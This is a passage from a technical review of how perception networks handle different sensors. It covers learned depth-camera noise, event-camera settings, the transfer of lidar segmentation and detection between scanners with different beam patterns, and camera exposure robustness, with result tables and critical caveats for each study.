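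*NeuRIO* shows that lasting faults matter even when the network only estimates positions and does not steer the robots. A network with memory learns from these faults how long to rely on an old reading. Li and colleagues set the simulator's ranges using separate recordings from one of the systems they tested, so the result does not show transfer to unknown hardware.

Relying on memory can also cause errors. In one demonstration, the CAP robot climbed four stairs with its lens covered and then reached flat ground. Its depth branch still predicted stairs, so it took one needlessly high step before walking normally. A version trained without replacing the depth branch's output took two such steps. This is a single case, and the two versions had almost the same success rates in simulation.

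Feedback also affects what training has to cover, because a robot that has drifted towards the edge of a platform sees it from an angle that a perfect walker would never meet. CAP learned by trial and error with the corrupted images, so its training included the results of its own mistakes. A controller that learns from recordings of good performances may have no examples of how to recover.

### Noise learned from real cameras

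Liang and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the faults of real depth cameras. It takes a clean simulated depth image D and a colour image of the same scene, and produces

D_noisy = (1 − M)·(D + R)

where M is 1 at each hole and 0 elsewhere, and R is the distance error at the other pixels. One part of PRISM predicts M and another generates R. A vision network trained earlier on many images supplies information about the scene, which helps PRISM put holes on a metal can but not on the table beside it.

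The training data contained 45,000 images from seven real cameras, each image paired with a clean version. The cameras' failure codes marked the holes. Since holes often cover less than a tenth of an image, a network could score well by never predicting any, so the team gave errors on hole pixels three times the weight of other errors.

For the robot test, Liang and colleagues simulated successful runs of six tasks, such as stacking cubes and putting bread in a microwave. They added noise to the depth images in various ways, trained three kinds of control network on each version of the images, and ran the trained networks on two real robot arms.

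| Depth images used in training | Average success on real robots |
|---|---|
| Clean simulation | 38.9% |
| Hand-set noise | 53.4% |
| Physical simulation of an active stereo camera | 78.2% |
| Stable-Sim2Real, another learned noise model | 89.1% |
| PRISM | 92.1% |

PRISM's lead over hand-set noise depends heavily on the task. With one of the control networks, robots trained with hand-set noise averaged 18.7 successes in 20 attempts at putting a can on a plate, against 20 with PRISM. On the microwave task, where the door has a partly transparent window, the averages were 3.7 and 16.7. A robot cannot learn from random holes that a window full of strange distances is a solid obstacle. PRISM's lead over Stable-Sim2Real is much less certain, at six successes in 360 attempts with the same control network.

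Both arms used the RealSense D435, which also supplied training data for PRISM. The control networks trained without real images, but the noise they trained on came from a network that had learned from D435 data. The team also used measurements to align the simulated cameras with the real ones. The D435 was therefore a seen sensor model, and the robot results show transfer from simulation to that model only.

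Liang and colleagues tested PRISM on 654 images from an older Kinect camera that was not in its training data. The overlap between predicted and real holes was 0.923, compared with 0.952 on the D435. But this test measured only how well PRISM imitated the Kinect's noise, and no robot used the Kinect. The paper also says that the variety of training cameras makes PRISM independent of any one sensor. This conflicts with its list of limitations, which is safer to rely on and says that PRISM is tied to active stereo and does not transfer reliably to time-of-flight cameras or lidar.

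Learned noise seems preferable to hand-set corruption when the camera is known and the task depends on difficult materials. It requires less precise knowledge of one device than fitting a simulator, as VisionSIM does, but it still needs real recordings. Hand-set corruption needs no recordings and can include faults that few datasets contain, such as a covered lens. It is also fast enough for CAP to train 16,384 simulated robots at once, whereas PRISM generates distance errors in 50 rounds per image and adds them to recordings afterwards. PRISM also treats each frame separately, so its holes can flicker between frames. *Parkour in the Wild* avoids this by using hand-set holes that change slowly.

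The hand-set corruption in *PRISM* removed only 5 to 15% of pixels, with other settings chosen to match the noise in the training data, so the comparison does not fairly test everything hand-set corruption can do. CAP uses much wider ranges and includes lasting faults. Wide ranges seem safer for a camera not seen in training, but neither CAP nor PRISM tested a robot with such a camera.

### Event cameras at fourteen settings

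An event camera has no frames. Each pixel remembers the brightness at its last event and reports a new one when the logarithm of the brightness has changed by a threshold C:

log I(now) − log I(last event) = +C or −C

When a headlight comes into view and the brightness at a pixel rises fourfold, the logarithm of the brightness rises by 1.39. The pixel reports five events if its threshold C is 0.25, two if C is 0.5, and one if C is 1, so the same car produces denser data at lower thresholds. *Real-Time Drone Detection in Event Cameras via Per-Pixel Frequency Analysis* (2026) lists other adjustable settings, including filters and the refractory period, which is how long a pixel stays silent after an event. According to *Receding-Horizon Maximum-Likelihood Estimation of Neural-ODE Dynamics and Thresholds from Event Cameras* (2026), thresholds also change with temperature and ageing, among other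 causes, and can differ between pixels.

In *Sensor Generalization for Adaptive Sensing in Event-based Object Detection*, Saha, Schuster and Stricker (2026) of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence studied these settings in a driving simulator, without a physical camera. They drove the same routes through 13 towns with 14 settings, which varied the thresholds for brightening and darkening, the refractory period and the field of view. They tested how well two detectors, RVT and SSMS, found vehicles in towns that were absent from training. They trained one version of each detector at the standard setting only and another jointly on seven settings, most of them at the extremes of the ranges.

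| Test setting | In joint training? | RVT, standard only | RVT, joint | SSMS, standard only | SSMS, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (threshold 0.5, view 90°) | yes | 45.6 | 44.1 | 49.1 | 50.6 |
| Threshold 0.25 | yes | 44.5 | 45.9 | 52.0 | 53.9 |
| Threshold 0.75 | no | 35.7 | 37.7 | 38.7 | 42.0 |
| Threshold 1.0 | yes | 23.7 | 30.2 | 26.7 | 33.0 |
| Refractory period 25 ms | no | 45.6 | 44.5 | 49.0 | 51.0 |
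| View 45° | yes | 31.5 | 35.6 | 34.7 | 41.3 |
| View 135° | no | 31.2 | 36.0 | 32.1 | 41.3 |
| View 160° | yes | 7.3 | 17.1 | 7.1 | 17.6 |
| Thresholds 0.3 and 0.9, 15 ms, view 130° | no | 27.1 | 31.0 | 30.9 | 37.3 |

*Scores are average precision in per cent, which rises as a detector finds more vehicles, raises fewer false alarms and places its boxes more accurately.*

Detectors trained at the standard setting did worst with high thresholds and unusual fields of view. A lower threshold did little harm to RVT and improved SSMS, probably because it produces more events. The refractory period had little effect, even at 50 milliseconds, which limits each pixel to about one event per time window the detectors process. The detectors seem to rely more on where events occur than on how many there are.

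Joint training improved results by 2 to 10 points at every setting where the standard detectors did badly. The losses were small. RVT dropped 1.5 points at the standard setting and about 1 point when only the refractory period changed, while SSMS improved at every setting. The jointly trained detectors learned from seven times as many recordings in the same number of training steps, so some of the gain may come from the extra data.

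Even with joint training, scores at a threshold of 1.0 and a view of 160 degrees stayed far below those at the standard setting. Some of this loss is probably unavoidable. At 160 degrees, a car near the centre of the image is less than one-fifth as wide in pixels as at 90 degrees, and at a threshold of 1.0, a pixel produces no events until the brightness has changed by a factor of 2.7. Training a separate detector for each difficult setting would show how much of the loss comes from missing information and how much from having to handle seven settings at once, but Saha and colleagues did not do this.

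In their last group of tests, Saha and colleagues use new parameter values that all lie between the extremes used in joint training. The tests therefore show that the detectors can interpolate between known settings, but not that they can work outside that range, although the researchers describe these tests as going beyond the known values. They want such a detector for a camera that adjusts its own settings to save energy. This would create another closed loop, because a missed car could lead to a setting that makes the next one harder to detect. They have not yet tested that loop, and their simulated cameras keep their thresholds fixed during a recording, while the thresholds of real cameras can drift.

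## Lidar: moving between laser scanners with different beam patterns

A typical car lidar is a stack of lasers that spins on the roof. Each laser points at a fixed angle above or below the horizon and takes a thousand or more readings per turn. One turn produces a scan, a list of points in three dimensions. A segmentation network assigns each point a class, such as road or pedestrian, while a detection network draws boxes around objects.

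Most of the evidence on changing scanners comes from three driving datasets: KITTI from Germany, nuScenes from Boston and Singapore, and Waymo from the United States. *LiDAR Distillation* (Wei, Wei and colleagues, 2022) lists the scanners used in each as follows.

| Dataset | Beams | Vertical view | Average gap between beams | Points per beam in one turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 64 | −17.6° to 2.4° | 0.32° | 2,258 |
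| KITTI | 64 | −23.6° to 3.2° | 0.43° | 1,863 |
| nuScenes | 32 | −30° to 10° | 1.29° | 1,084 |

*The average gap is the vertical view divided by the number of gaps between beams.*

### Which points a scanner records

On flat ground, a beam that points at an angle θ below the horizon from a scanner at height h lands at a distance of

d = h / tan θ

As the scanner turns, the beam traces a ring of that radius on the ground. If the scanner is 1.8 metres up, a beam 5 degrees below the horizon traces a ring with a radius of 20.6 metres. The next beam up lands about 2 metres further out with KITTI's average gap between beams, and about 7 metres further out with nuScenes's. Mounting the scanner at 1.2 metres instead shrinks every ring by a third.

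If the lasers fire at the same rate, a scanner that spins twice as fast records half as many points on each ring. Spinning faster also reduces the distortion caused by the car's own movement. KITTI's scanner turns ten times a second, and a car at 60 kilometres per hour moves 1.7 metres during each turn, so the end of the ring does not meet its start. The nuScenes scanner turns twice as fast, which halves the mismatch at the same speed.

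A network trained on one scanner learns from scans in which the road appears as rings with a particular spacing. *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors* (Eskandar, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) suggests one way that a different spacing causes errors. Many networks divide space into small boxes and work from the boxes that contain points. At 10 metres, KITTI's beams are about 7 centimetres apart, so every 10-centimetre box up the front of a pedestrian normally contains a point. With a quarter of the beams, the gap is 30 centimetres and two boxes in three are empty, a pattern that was absent from the training data. Eskandar and colleagues tested this explanation by training detectors with taller boxes, which fewer beams can still fill. Average precision rose by 3 to 7 points on KITTI scans with only 16 of the 64 beams.

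### The transfer matrix

Rist and colleagues merged the three datasets' labels into ten shared classes, then trained the same segmentation network on each dataset in turn and tested it on all three.

| Trained on | Tested on KITTI | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 61.1 | 36.4 | 36.3 |
| nuScenes | 48.7 | 69.7 | 45.0 |
| Waymo | 49.2 | 43.4 | 74.7 |

*Scores are mIoU in per cent.*

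The networks average 68.5% on their own datasets and 43.2% on the others. On the same Waymo test scans, the network trained on KITTI scores 38.4 points lower than the one trained on Waymo. This is the largest such gap in the table, although both datasets use 64-beam scanners. The network trained on nuScenes, whose scanner has half as many beams, scores only 29.7 points lower than the Waymo network.

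Beam count is a poor guide here partly because Rist and colleagues, following common practice, merge the last five nuScenes scans into one input. By Wei and colleagues' averages, the merged input has about 170,000 points, compared with at most 115,000 in a KITTI scan. The network therefore gets more points from nuScenes, the supposedly sparse dataset, though in a different pattern.

### Sparser and denser scanners

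*Instant Domain Augmentation for LiDAR Semantic Segmentation* (Ryu, Hwang and Park) isolated the effect of the beam pattern by converting KITTI scans into those of other scanners while keeping the streets, cars and labels the same.

| Trained on | Tested on 64 beams | Tested on 32 beams | Tested on 16 beams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 beams | 62.8 | 24.3 | 13.8 |
| 32 beams | 45.6 | 43.2 | 25.4 |
| 16 beams | 33.7 | 29.7 | 34.1 |

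*Scores are mIoU in per cent, for virtual Velodyne scanners.*

If a network has not been prepared for a new scanner, switching to a sparser one does more harm than switching to a denser one. Replacing a 64-beam scanner with a 16-beam one lowers the score from 62.8% to 13.8%, while the opposite replacement barely changes it, from 34.1% to 33.7%. Eskandar and colleagues found a similar pattern in detection, where all nine detectors they trained on 16-beam KITTI scans did better on 64 beams than on 16.

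A network can perform worse even when the new scanner is denser than the one it was trained on. In a simulation in *From One to the Power of Many* (Uecker and Zöllner, 2024), a network trained on 64-beam scans scored 76.1% on 64-beam scans, 57.4% on 128-beam scans and 46.6% on 32-beam scans.

(Ryu and colleagues also tested KPConv, a network that works on points directly. It fell from 54.7% to 0.02% on 32 beams, which is less than a program would score by calling every point road. A result that low may reflect a technical fault as well as the new beam pattern.)

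Preparing a network for a sparser scanner is much easier than preparing it for a denser one. A program can delete every second beam from a scan, and the remaining points are still real measurements with correct labels. Adding a beam requires guessing what the laser would have hit. If one beam hits a pedestrian at 10 metres and the next hits a wall at 20 metres, simple interpolation puts a point at 15 metres, in empty air.

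Wei and colleagues found that filling in missing lidar beams made a detector less accurate. The detector, trained on 64-beam scans, reached an average precision of 65.9% on moderately difficult cars when given 32-beam KITTI scans. Its average precision fell to 54.6% when they first filled in the missing beams by interpolation, and to 62.6% when they used a neural network trained to sharpen images.

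### Dropping beams

DGLSS, a segmentation method that Kim, Kang and colleagues published in 2023, takes advantage of how easy it is to delete beams. At each training step, it removes a random selection of beams from a scan and trains the network to label the points in both the full and the thinned version. One extra loss encourages the network to compute similar features for the same place in the two versions. Another keeps the relations between classes stable, so that "car" stays about as close to "truck" as before. After training, the network processes scans without removing any beams.

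Rist and colleagues list DGLSS at 44.8% from KITTI to nuScenes and 49.6% from Waymo to nuScenes, compared with 36.4% and 43.4% for their plain training. The two methods use different networks, so dropping beams may not account for all of the difference. They also note that DGLSS needs a dense scanner to start from. When moving from a sparse scanner to a dense one, the full method did worse than a simplified version that only drops beams.

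Eskandar and colleagues tested beam dropping alone in the PV-RCNN detector. They halved the number of beams in 30% of the training scans and quartered it in 20%. On KITTI scans with 16 beams, average precision for cars rose from 54.1% to 71.6%, close to the 72.7% of a detector trained on 16-beam scans. But the team had made these test scans by deleting beams, as they did in training. When the detector was trained on Waymo and tested on nuScenes, where the vertical field of view also differs, average precision rose only from 20.4% to 24.0%, compared with 37.9% for a detector trained on nuScenes.

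LiDAR Distillation, by Wei and colleagues, aims at one known scanner. Simply matching the number of beams would be wrong if they cover different angles, so the method first calculates how many of the source scanner's beams give the target's density:

equivalent beams = target beams × (source view / target view)

For Waymo to nuScenes this is 32 × 20/40 = 16, so the method keeps 16 of Waymo's 64 beams and about half the points in each beam. It then trains a detector, the teacher, on full scans. A second copy, the student, starts with the teacher's weights and trains on the thinned scans, with an extra loss that keeps its internal features close to the teacher's in regions that may contain objects. If the gap in density is large, the method halves the beams in stages, and each student becomes the teacher for the next stage.

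On KITTI scans with 16 beams and half the points in each beam, the method raised average precision from 38.8% to 55.2%. Another detector, trained on Waymo and tested on nuScenes, improved from 17.2% to 22.9%, but its score on Waymo fell from 54.0% to 40.0%. The method uses no training scans from the target scanner, though it needs that scanner's beam count, vertical field of view and points per beam.

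Adapting a detector with target scans can make it less accurate. Wei and colleagues also tried ST3D, an adaptation method that retrains a detector on its own predictions for unlabelled target scans. When only the beam count changed, from 64 to 32, ST3D lowered average precision from 65.9% to 57.6%. A detector that misses objects in sparse scans presumably produces bad labels for its own retraining.

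### Re-rendering scans for virtual scanners

Deleting beams can't move a scanner or change its angles. Ryu and colleagues do both by first building a rough model of the street. Their program uses the car's known movements to combine scans recorded near the same spot in one set of coordinates, which fills many of the gaps between beams. Moving objects need separate treatment, because a passing car would otherwise leave a trail of copies. For nuScenes, the program uses each object's labelled boxes to line up its points across scans. SemanticKITTI, the segmentation version of KITTI, has no such boxes, so its moving objects stay smeared. The program then divides the model into 10-centimetre cubes and gives every point in a cube the most common label in that cube.

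Next it places a virtual scanner in the model, shifted from the real one by up to 1 metre forwards or backwards, 50 centimetres sideways and 10 centimetres up or down, and turned by up to 30 degrees. It draws a number of beams from 16 to 128, a highest angle between 0 and 15 degrees and a lowest between −30 and 0. The virtual scan is a grid with one row per beam and 1,024 or 2,048 columns. A point at azimuth α and elevation ε falls into

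column = ½ · (1 − α/π) · (number of columns)

row = (1 − (ε − lowest) / (highest − lowest)) · (number of beams)

If several points fall into the same cell, the program keeps only the nearest, because a real laser would have stopped there. It then distorts the scan as if the car were moving at up to 60 kilometres per hour and possibly turning. Finally, it cuts wedges from two virtual scans and joins them, so one training example can contain parts of two streets and two beam patterns. The whole process takes about 3 milliseconds per scan.

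The team trained on KITTI, added one step at a time and tested on nuScenes.

| Training scans | mIoU on nuScenes |
|---|---|
| Original KITTI scans | 36.6% |
| Re-rendered with the nuScenes scanner's specification | 37.1% |
| Re-rendered with random beam patterns | 40.1% |
| + random position and heading | 42.7% |
| + distortion from movement | 43.0% |
| + two scans joined | 45.0% |

*Each score is an average of three runs, with standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.4 points.*

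Training with random scanners helped more than training with an imitation of the target scanner, as in Billot and colleagues' experiments with brain scans. The imitation's half-point gain is within the noise. Rist and colleagues say that this method needs accurate sensor specifications, but only the experiment in the second row used a specification.

In the main comparison, re-rendering raised the score of a model trained on KITTI and tested on nuScenes from 37.8% to 45.9%. In the other direction, it raised the score from 36.1% to 48.3%, which is more impressive because beam dropping offers little help there. PolarMix, a simpler method that only swaps wedges and objects between scans, did just as well from KITTI to nuScenes, at 45.8%, but reached only 39.1% in the other direction. Ryu and colleagues suspect that it works from KITTI to nuScenes because distant parts of a KITTI scan are already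 about as sparse as a nuScenes scan.

The network trained on random scanners also did well on the virtual ones, scoring 61.5% with 64 beams, 44.7% with 32 and 33.4% with 16. Each score was within 2 points of that of the network trained for that scanner, or higher. However, the same program produced the training and test scans, so these tests leave out any effect it does not simulate. The program also handles only spinning scanners, apart from one early trial with another type, and needs accurate records of the car's movement.

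### Accumulated scans as input or as target

3DLabelProp, which Sanchez, Deschaud and Goulette published in 2023, also accumulates several successive scans into one point cloud, but gives the result to the network directly. It uses hand-written geometric rules to pass labels from labelled points to their neighbours, and trains the network on a thinned version of the cloud. Because the car moves, the rings of each scan fall in slightly different places. The accumulated cloud therefore depends less on where any one beam pointed, and clouds from different scanners look more alike than single scans do.

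Rist and colleagues use accumulated scans only to make the network's training target, and leave the input as the scanner recorded it. To make the target, they align the scans, remove moving objects from all but the current one and keep at most a few points in each 16-centimetre box. This increases the number of labelled points by about half on KITTI and Waymo, and three and a half times on nuScenes. They also choose points along each laser's path before it hit something, and label these as free space.

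The last part of their network takes any position in space and predicts what is there. During training, it makes predictions at the accumulated points and the free-space points, many of which lie between the beams of the input scan, so it has to predict that the road continues between two rings and that the air above it is empty. After training, the program runs predictions only at the points in the scan and ignores the free-space class, so the extra training adds no computing time in use.

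| Transfer | Plain training | Occupancy target | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes to Waymo | 45.0 | 52.5 | +7.5 |
| Waymo to nuScenes | 43.4 | 50.2 | +6.8 |
| KITTI to nuScenes | 36.4 | 34.5 | −1.9 |
| KITTI to Waymo | 36.3 | 36.0 | −0.3 |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 48.7 | 47.2 | −1.5 |
| Waymo to KITTI | 49.2 | 47.5 | −1.7 |

*Scores are mIoU in per cent.*

The average over the six transfers rises by only 1.5 points, because every transfer to or from KITTI gets slightly worse. The two large gains are still interesting because they required neither changing the input nor simulating another scanner. When models were tested on the same scanner they were trained on, the occupancy target raised the score by 1.2 points on nuScenes but lowered it by 1.0 on Waymo and 2.8 on KITTI.

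Rist and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with another class list, which separates terrain from vegetation. This also allowed a comparison with 3DLabelProp.

| Method | KITTI to nuScenes | nuScenes to KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 28.3 | 45.2 |
| Occupancy target | 32.5 | 46.2 |
| 3DLabelProp | 42.7 | 50.5 |

*Scores are mIoU in per cent.*

With these classes, the occupancy target helps both transfers. It is unclear why the sign of the effect changed. Rist and colleagues do not report repeated runs, and differences of 1 or 2 points are about as large as the variation between runs in Ryu and colleagues' experiment. The 4.2-point gain from KITTI to nuScenes is less likely to come from such variation, so the choice of classes probably matters. 3DLabelProp did clearly better in both directions, which suggests that changing the input is still more effective. Rist and colleagues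 point out that the two methods could also be combined.

### Cities, traffic and labels

Every transfer between datasets changes more than the scanner. KITTI includes quieter areas and motorways, whereas nuScenes and Waymo come mainly from dense cities. Rist and colleagues doubt that the beam pattern explains why KITTI is so difficult, since the patterns differ between all three datasets. They suspect that the difficulty comes from the surroundings, the mix of objects and the limited variety of KITTI's test scenes.

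An experiment by Eskandar and colleagues shows how large such effects can be. Many detectors start from an anchor, a template box about the size of an average car in the training data, and adjust it to fit each car. A box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true box closely, so a detector can find a car and still get no credit because it drew the box too large. One detector trained on Waymo had an average precision of 16.4% on KITTI's cars. When the researchers changed only the anchor's size, without retraining, the score rose to 66.8%. About 50 points of the loss, which might have been blamed on the change of scanner, therefore came mostly from the difference in car size.

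On nuScenes, where cars are about as large as in Waymo, the same anchor-size adjustment raised the score only from 18.7% to 21.3%. Transfer from Waymo to nuScenes is therefore a better test of the scanner's effect, although the cities also differ. Ryu and colleagues' virtual scans avoid that difference. The adjustment does not solve the problem of unseen scanners, because the team used labelled data from the target dataset to choose the anchor size.

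### Pooling datasets

A developer with several datasets can train on all of them. Rist and colleagues trained their plain network on two datasets and tested it on a third.

| Unseen dataset | Best single training dataset | Other two pooled | Trained on the dataset itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 45.0 | 50.6 | 74.7 |
| nuScenes | 43.4 | 52.7 | 69.7 |
| KITTI | 49.2 | 52.0 | 61.1 |

*Scores are mIoU in per cent.*

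Pooling closed only about a fifth to a third of the gap in each case. The pooled data contained more cities as well as more scanners, so the table cannot show which kind of variety helped. Adding the occupancy target then raised the score by 1.4 points on Waymo and 2.2 on nuScenes, but lowered it by 0.3 on KITTI. Pooling and the occupancy target seem to fix some of the same errors.

A single network trained on all three datasets scored 63.6% on KITTI, 65.4% on nuScenes and 68.9% on Waymo. Compared with a separate network for each dataset, it gained 2.5 points on KITTI but lost 4.3 on nuScenes and 5.8 on Waymo. With the occupancy target, all three scores were 4 to 6 points lower. For scanners that a company already uses, a separate network for each may still be the better choice. For a scanner not yet chosen, pooling datasets takes little extra work and seems worth doing, though two datasets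 do not come close to replacing data from the scanner itself.

### Measuring invariance without labels

All the scores so far need labelled scans from the new scanner, which are expensive. Uecker and Zöllner propose a measure that needs only unlabelled scans. It uses features, the numbers a network computes for each point before choosing the point's class. If the features barely change when another scanner records the same place, the classes should not change much either.

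Let fᵢ be the features of a point recorded by the reference scanner, and f′ᵢ those of the matching point from another set-up at the same moment. Each point from the new set-up is matched to its nearest neighbour within 1 metre. The normalised feature similarity is

NFS = (1/N) Σ cos( (fᵢ − μ)/σ, (f′ᵢ − μ)/σ )

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each feature on the reference scans. Without this correction, a large constant in every feature would make any two points look similar.

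To check the NFS measure, Uecker and Zöllner simulated the same drives with many lidar set-ups that differed in number of beams, field of view and number of scanners. They then tested several networks trained on one 64-beam scanner on these set-ups. NFS accounted for 92% of the variation in how much of its original mIoU a network kept.

They also used these simulations to test a remedy for cars with several lidars, whose merged scans are denser than any in a single-scanner dataset. In half of the training examples, they added a copy of the whole scan, shifted by up to 1 metre and turned by up to 0.05 degrees. With four scanners at the corners of the roof, this raised the score from 38.4% to 72.5%, close to the 74.9% on the original scanner. With a single 128-beam scanner, the score rose from 57.4% to 70.2%.

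This result is compatible with Wei and colleagues' finding that invented beams do harm. They gave invented points to a detector that had not been trained on any, whereas Uecker and Zöllner add them during training, with labels, so the network learns to tolerate the extra density.

For a real-world test, Uecker and Zöllner trained on SemanticKITTI and used unlabelled recordings from a research car with four 128-beam lidars. The similarity between one scanner and all four merged rose from 63.8% to 80.3% with the copied scans. Because the reference was one of the car's own scanners rather than the one used for training, the result shows consistency within the new car more than successful transfer to it. A network that mislabels the same wall in the same way with every scanner would also get a high NFS. The measure is useful for finding set-ups on which a network performs poorly, but it can't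 replace labelled tests.

### Scanners on cars, drones and aircraft

Scanners on aircraft differ far more from those on cars than any two car lidars differ from each other, because aircraft scanners mainly record roofs and car scanners mainly record walls. *Cross-view Domain Generalization via Geometric Consistency for LiDAR Semantic Segmentation* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) prepares a network for such changes by altering its training scenes. The method places a virtual scanner 2 to 64 metres above a random spot on the ground and keeps only the nearest point in each direction. It also thins the scene or adds points along its surfaces, so that the typical spacing varies from 1 to 50 centimetres. The network learns to label both the original and the altered scene, and to predict from either one which parts of the original contain something.

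The team trained on drone scans of a German village and tested on two datasets that it had kept out of training.

| Method | Car scanner (Paris and Lille) | Aircraft scanner (Vaihingen) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 66.1 | 31.2 |
| DGLSS | 64.2 | 37.0 |
| CoSMix, which uses unlabelled target scans | 71.8 | 38.7 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 72.9 | 55.2 |

*Scores are mIoU in per cent, over five classes.*

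The gain is largest on the aircraft scans, which have only 4 to 7 points per square metre, against about 800 in the drone scans. The score for buildings alone rose from 25.1% to 79.1%. DGLSS, which imitates a loss of beams, did slightly worse than plain training on the car scans, where the viewpoint changed but the density did not fall. In a second test, Zhao and colleagues' method was trained on synthetic drone data and gained 3.5 percentage points on car scans from Toronto and 5.9 on another set of aircraft scans. The scans differ in location as well as scanner, so these gains may include better transfer to new scenery.

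Simulators may soon make it easier to produce varied training scans. *Into the LidarVerse* (Che, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that generates lidar recordings with a neural network. It reports that a single version of the simulator's encoder handles scanners with 32, 64 and 128 beams, as well as a scan pattern it was not trained on. Like the VisionSIM result, this one is about reproducing scans, not about perception models trained on them.

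## Ordinary cameras: exposure settings and mounting positions

Unlike a lidar, an ordinary camera doesn't supply its own light or measure distance directly. Its images depend on how much light the exposure settings let in, and a network has to work out distances from where things appear in the image and how large they look. Researchers can study the effects of exposure and mounting position by keeping the scene fixed and photographing one picture at many settings or filming one simulated street from many positions.

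### The same pictures at many exposure settings

In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) rephotographed 2,000 pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web photographs. They displayed each picture on a large screen in an otherwise dark room and photographed it while a computer changed the camera's settings and switched two ceiling lamps on or off. They then cropped each photograph to the picture on the screen. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs.

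Half the pictures were for testing. The team photographed each of these at every combination of three ISO values (250, 2,000 and 16,000), three exposure times (1/4, 1/60 and 1/1000 of a second) and three apertures (f/5, f/9 and f/16), with the lamps on and off. They also took five shots with automatic exposure under each lighting condition. For a fixed scene, the brightness of the image is roughly

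brightness ∝ ISO · t / N²

where t is the exposure time and N is the f-number. The brightest of the 27 combinations is therefore about 160,000 times as bright as the darkest. Some of the photographs are almost white or black, and no network could recover what they showed.

| Network | Parameters | Original pictures | Automatic exposure | Average of 27 settings | Best single setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
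| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 86.3 | 32.2 | 50.2 | 80.1 |
| ResNet-50, more training data and digital augmentation | 26 million | 87.0 | 53.3 | 61.4 | 84.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5 million | 88.1 | 51.4 | 58.1 | 83.8 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 632 million | 94.7 | 79.1 | 77.6 | 94.7 |
| DINOv2-g | 1.1 billion | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.6 | 94.2 |

*Scores are accuracy in per cent.*

Accuracy depended heavily on the exposure setting. With the lamps on, the plain ResNet-50 averaged 79.0% on its five best settings and 4.5% on its five worst. Larger networks lost less accuracy between their best and worst settings, but EfficientNet-B0 at its best setting still beat OpenCLIP-h with automatic exposure, although OpenCLIP-h has more than 100 times as many parameters. The best setting was picked by its test accuracy, but with only 27 candidates this can't have inflated the scores much.

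For most networks, automatic exposure did worse than a random manual setting. Baek and colleagues point out that camera makers design automatic exposure for human taste. The set-up may also be part of the reason, because a camera that measures the whole view tends to overexpose a bright screen in a dark room. The experiment also leaves out much of what exposure settings do on a road, since a flat, motionless picture hardly shows the motion blur of a long exposure or the blurred background of a wide aperture.

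ImageNet-ES used one camera at different settings, so the lens, sensor and image-processing software stayed fixed, though all three would differ in another camera. The networks in the table had not been trained on the ImageNet-ES camera, but testing them on one new camera cannot show how much accuracy varies from camera to camera.

### Digital corruptions and real exposures

Most robustness tests alter existing image files instead of taking new photographs. The best known, ImageNet-C, adds noise, blur, brightness changes and other corruptions to ImageNet pictures. If these corruptions were a good substitute for real exposure changes, a training method that helped on ImageNet-C should also help on ImageNet-ES. Baek and colleagues tested this by training ResNet-50 further on several kinds of images.

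| Further training on | Original pictures | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped and flipped pictures | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| + simple colour changes | 85.8 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| + two stronger digital methods | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| Cropped and flipped pictures, half of them real captures | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| All digital changes, half of them real captures | 84.0 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

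*Scores are accuracy in per cent.*

Training with the stronger digital methods, AugMix and DeepAugment, raised scores by 5.7 points on ImageNet-C but lowered them by 1.3 on ImageNet-ES. Training on real captures raised scores by 6.2 points on ImageNet-ES and by less than 1 on ImageNet-C. ImageNet-C, the digital test, was therefore a poor guide to which training would help with real exposures.

This result has two caveats. First, digital augmentation may help if there is enough of it, since a ResNet-50 trained with the same two digital methods from an earlier stage, and on a larger dataset, did 11.2 points better than the plain one over the 27 settings. Second, the real captures came from the same camera, screen and room as the test photographs, though at other settings. They show that exposure training helps on a camera already seen, but it is unclear how much of the 6.2 points would remain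 on a different camera.

Baek and colleagues tested whether five methods for spotting unusual inputs could detect when camera settings had ruined an image. The newer methods, designed to flag unfamiliar kinds of object, did worse than simply checking the network's confidence. One of the newest, ViM, tended to accept photographs as normal at settings where the classifier got almost everything wrong.

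### Choosing the settings for the model

Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, use that confidence to control the camera. Their method, Lens, photographs the scene at several settings p, runs the classifier on every photograph x_p and keeps the one with the highest class probability:

chosen setting = argmax over p of [ max over c of P(c | x_p) ]

Suppose the classifier labels a dog "dog" with probability 0.7 at a normal exposure and 0.9 at a bright one. Lens keeps the bright one. If the classifier labels a very dark exposure "bat" with probability 0.95, Lens keeps that instead and gets the answer wrong. Taking the most confident of many attempts makes this kind of mistake more likely, so the method depends on a well-calibrated classifier, one whose probabilities match how often it is right.

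A second dataset from the same team, ImageNet-ES Diverse, uses 1,000 printed pictures under six lighting arrangements. Prints only reflect light, so room lighting affects how they look more than it does for a screen.

| Choice of setting | ImageNet-ES | ImageNet-ES Diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic exposure | 59.8 | 34.2 |
| Random setting | 65.6 | 21.4 |
| One fixed setting for both datasets, chosen in hindsight | 73.4 | 58.3 |
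| Lens | 85.6 | 59.8 |
| Best setting for each picture, chosen in hindsight | 95.4 | 77.3 |

*Scores are accuracy in per cent, averaged over 12 networks.*

Automatic exposure beats a random setting on the prints but not on the screen, which is consistent with the screen's glow having misled it. Lens clearly beats automatic exposure on both datasets, but its advantage over a good fixed setting is less clear. The fixed setting in the table had to serve both a glowing screen and dim prints, which need different exposures. With each network's best fixed setting for the screen alone, taken from the 2024 experiment, all 11 networks that appear in both studies scored 1 to 4 points higher than with Lens. Choosing the setting for every picture therefore seems to help mainly when the lighting changes. The last row is too high a target, because it counts a picture as correct if any of 27 attempts is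 right, including lucky guesses.

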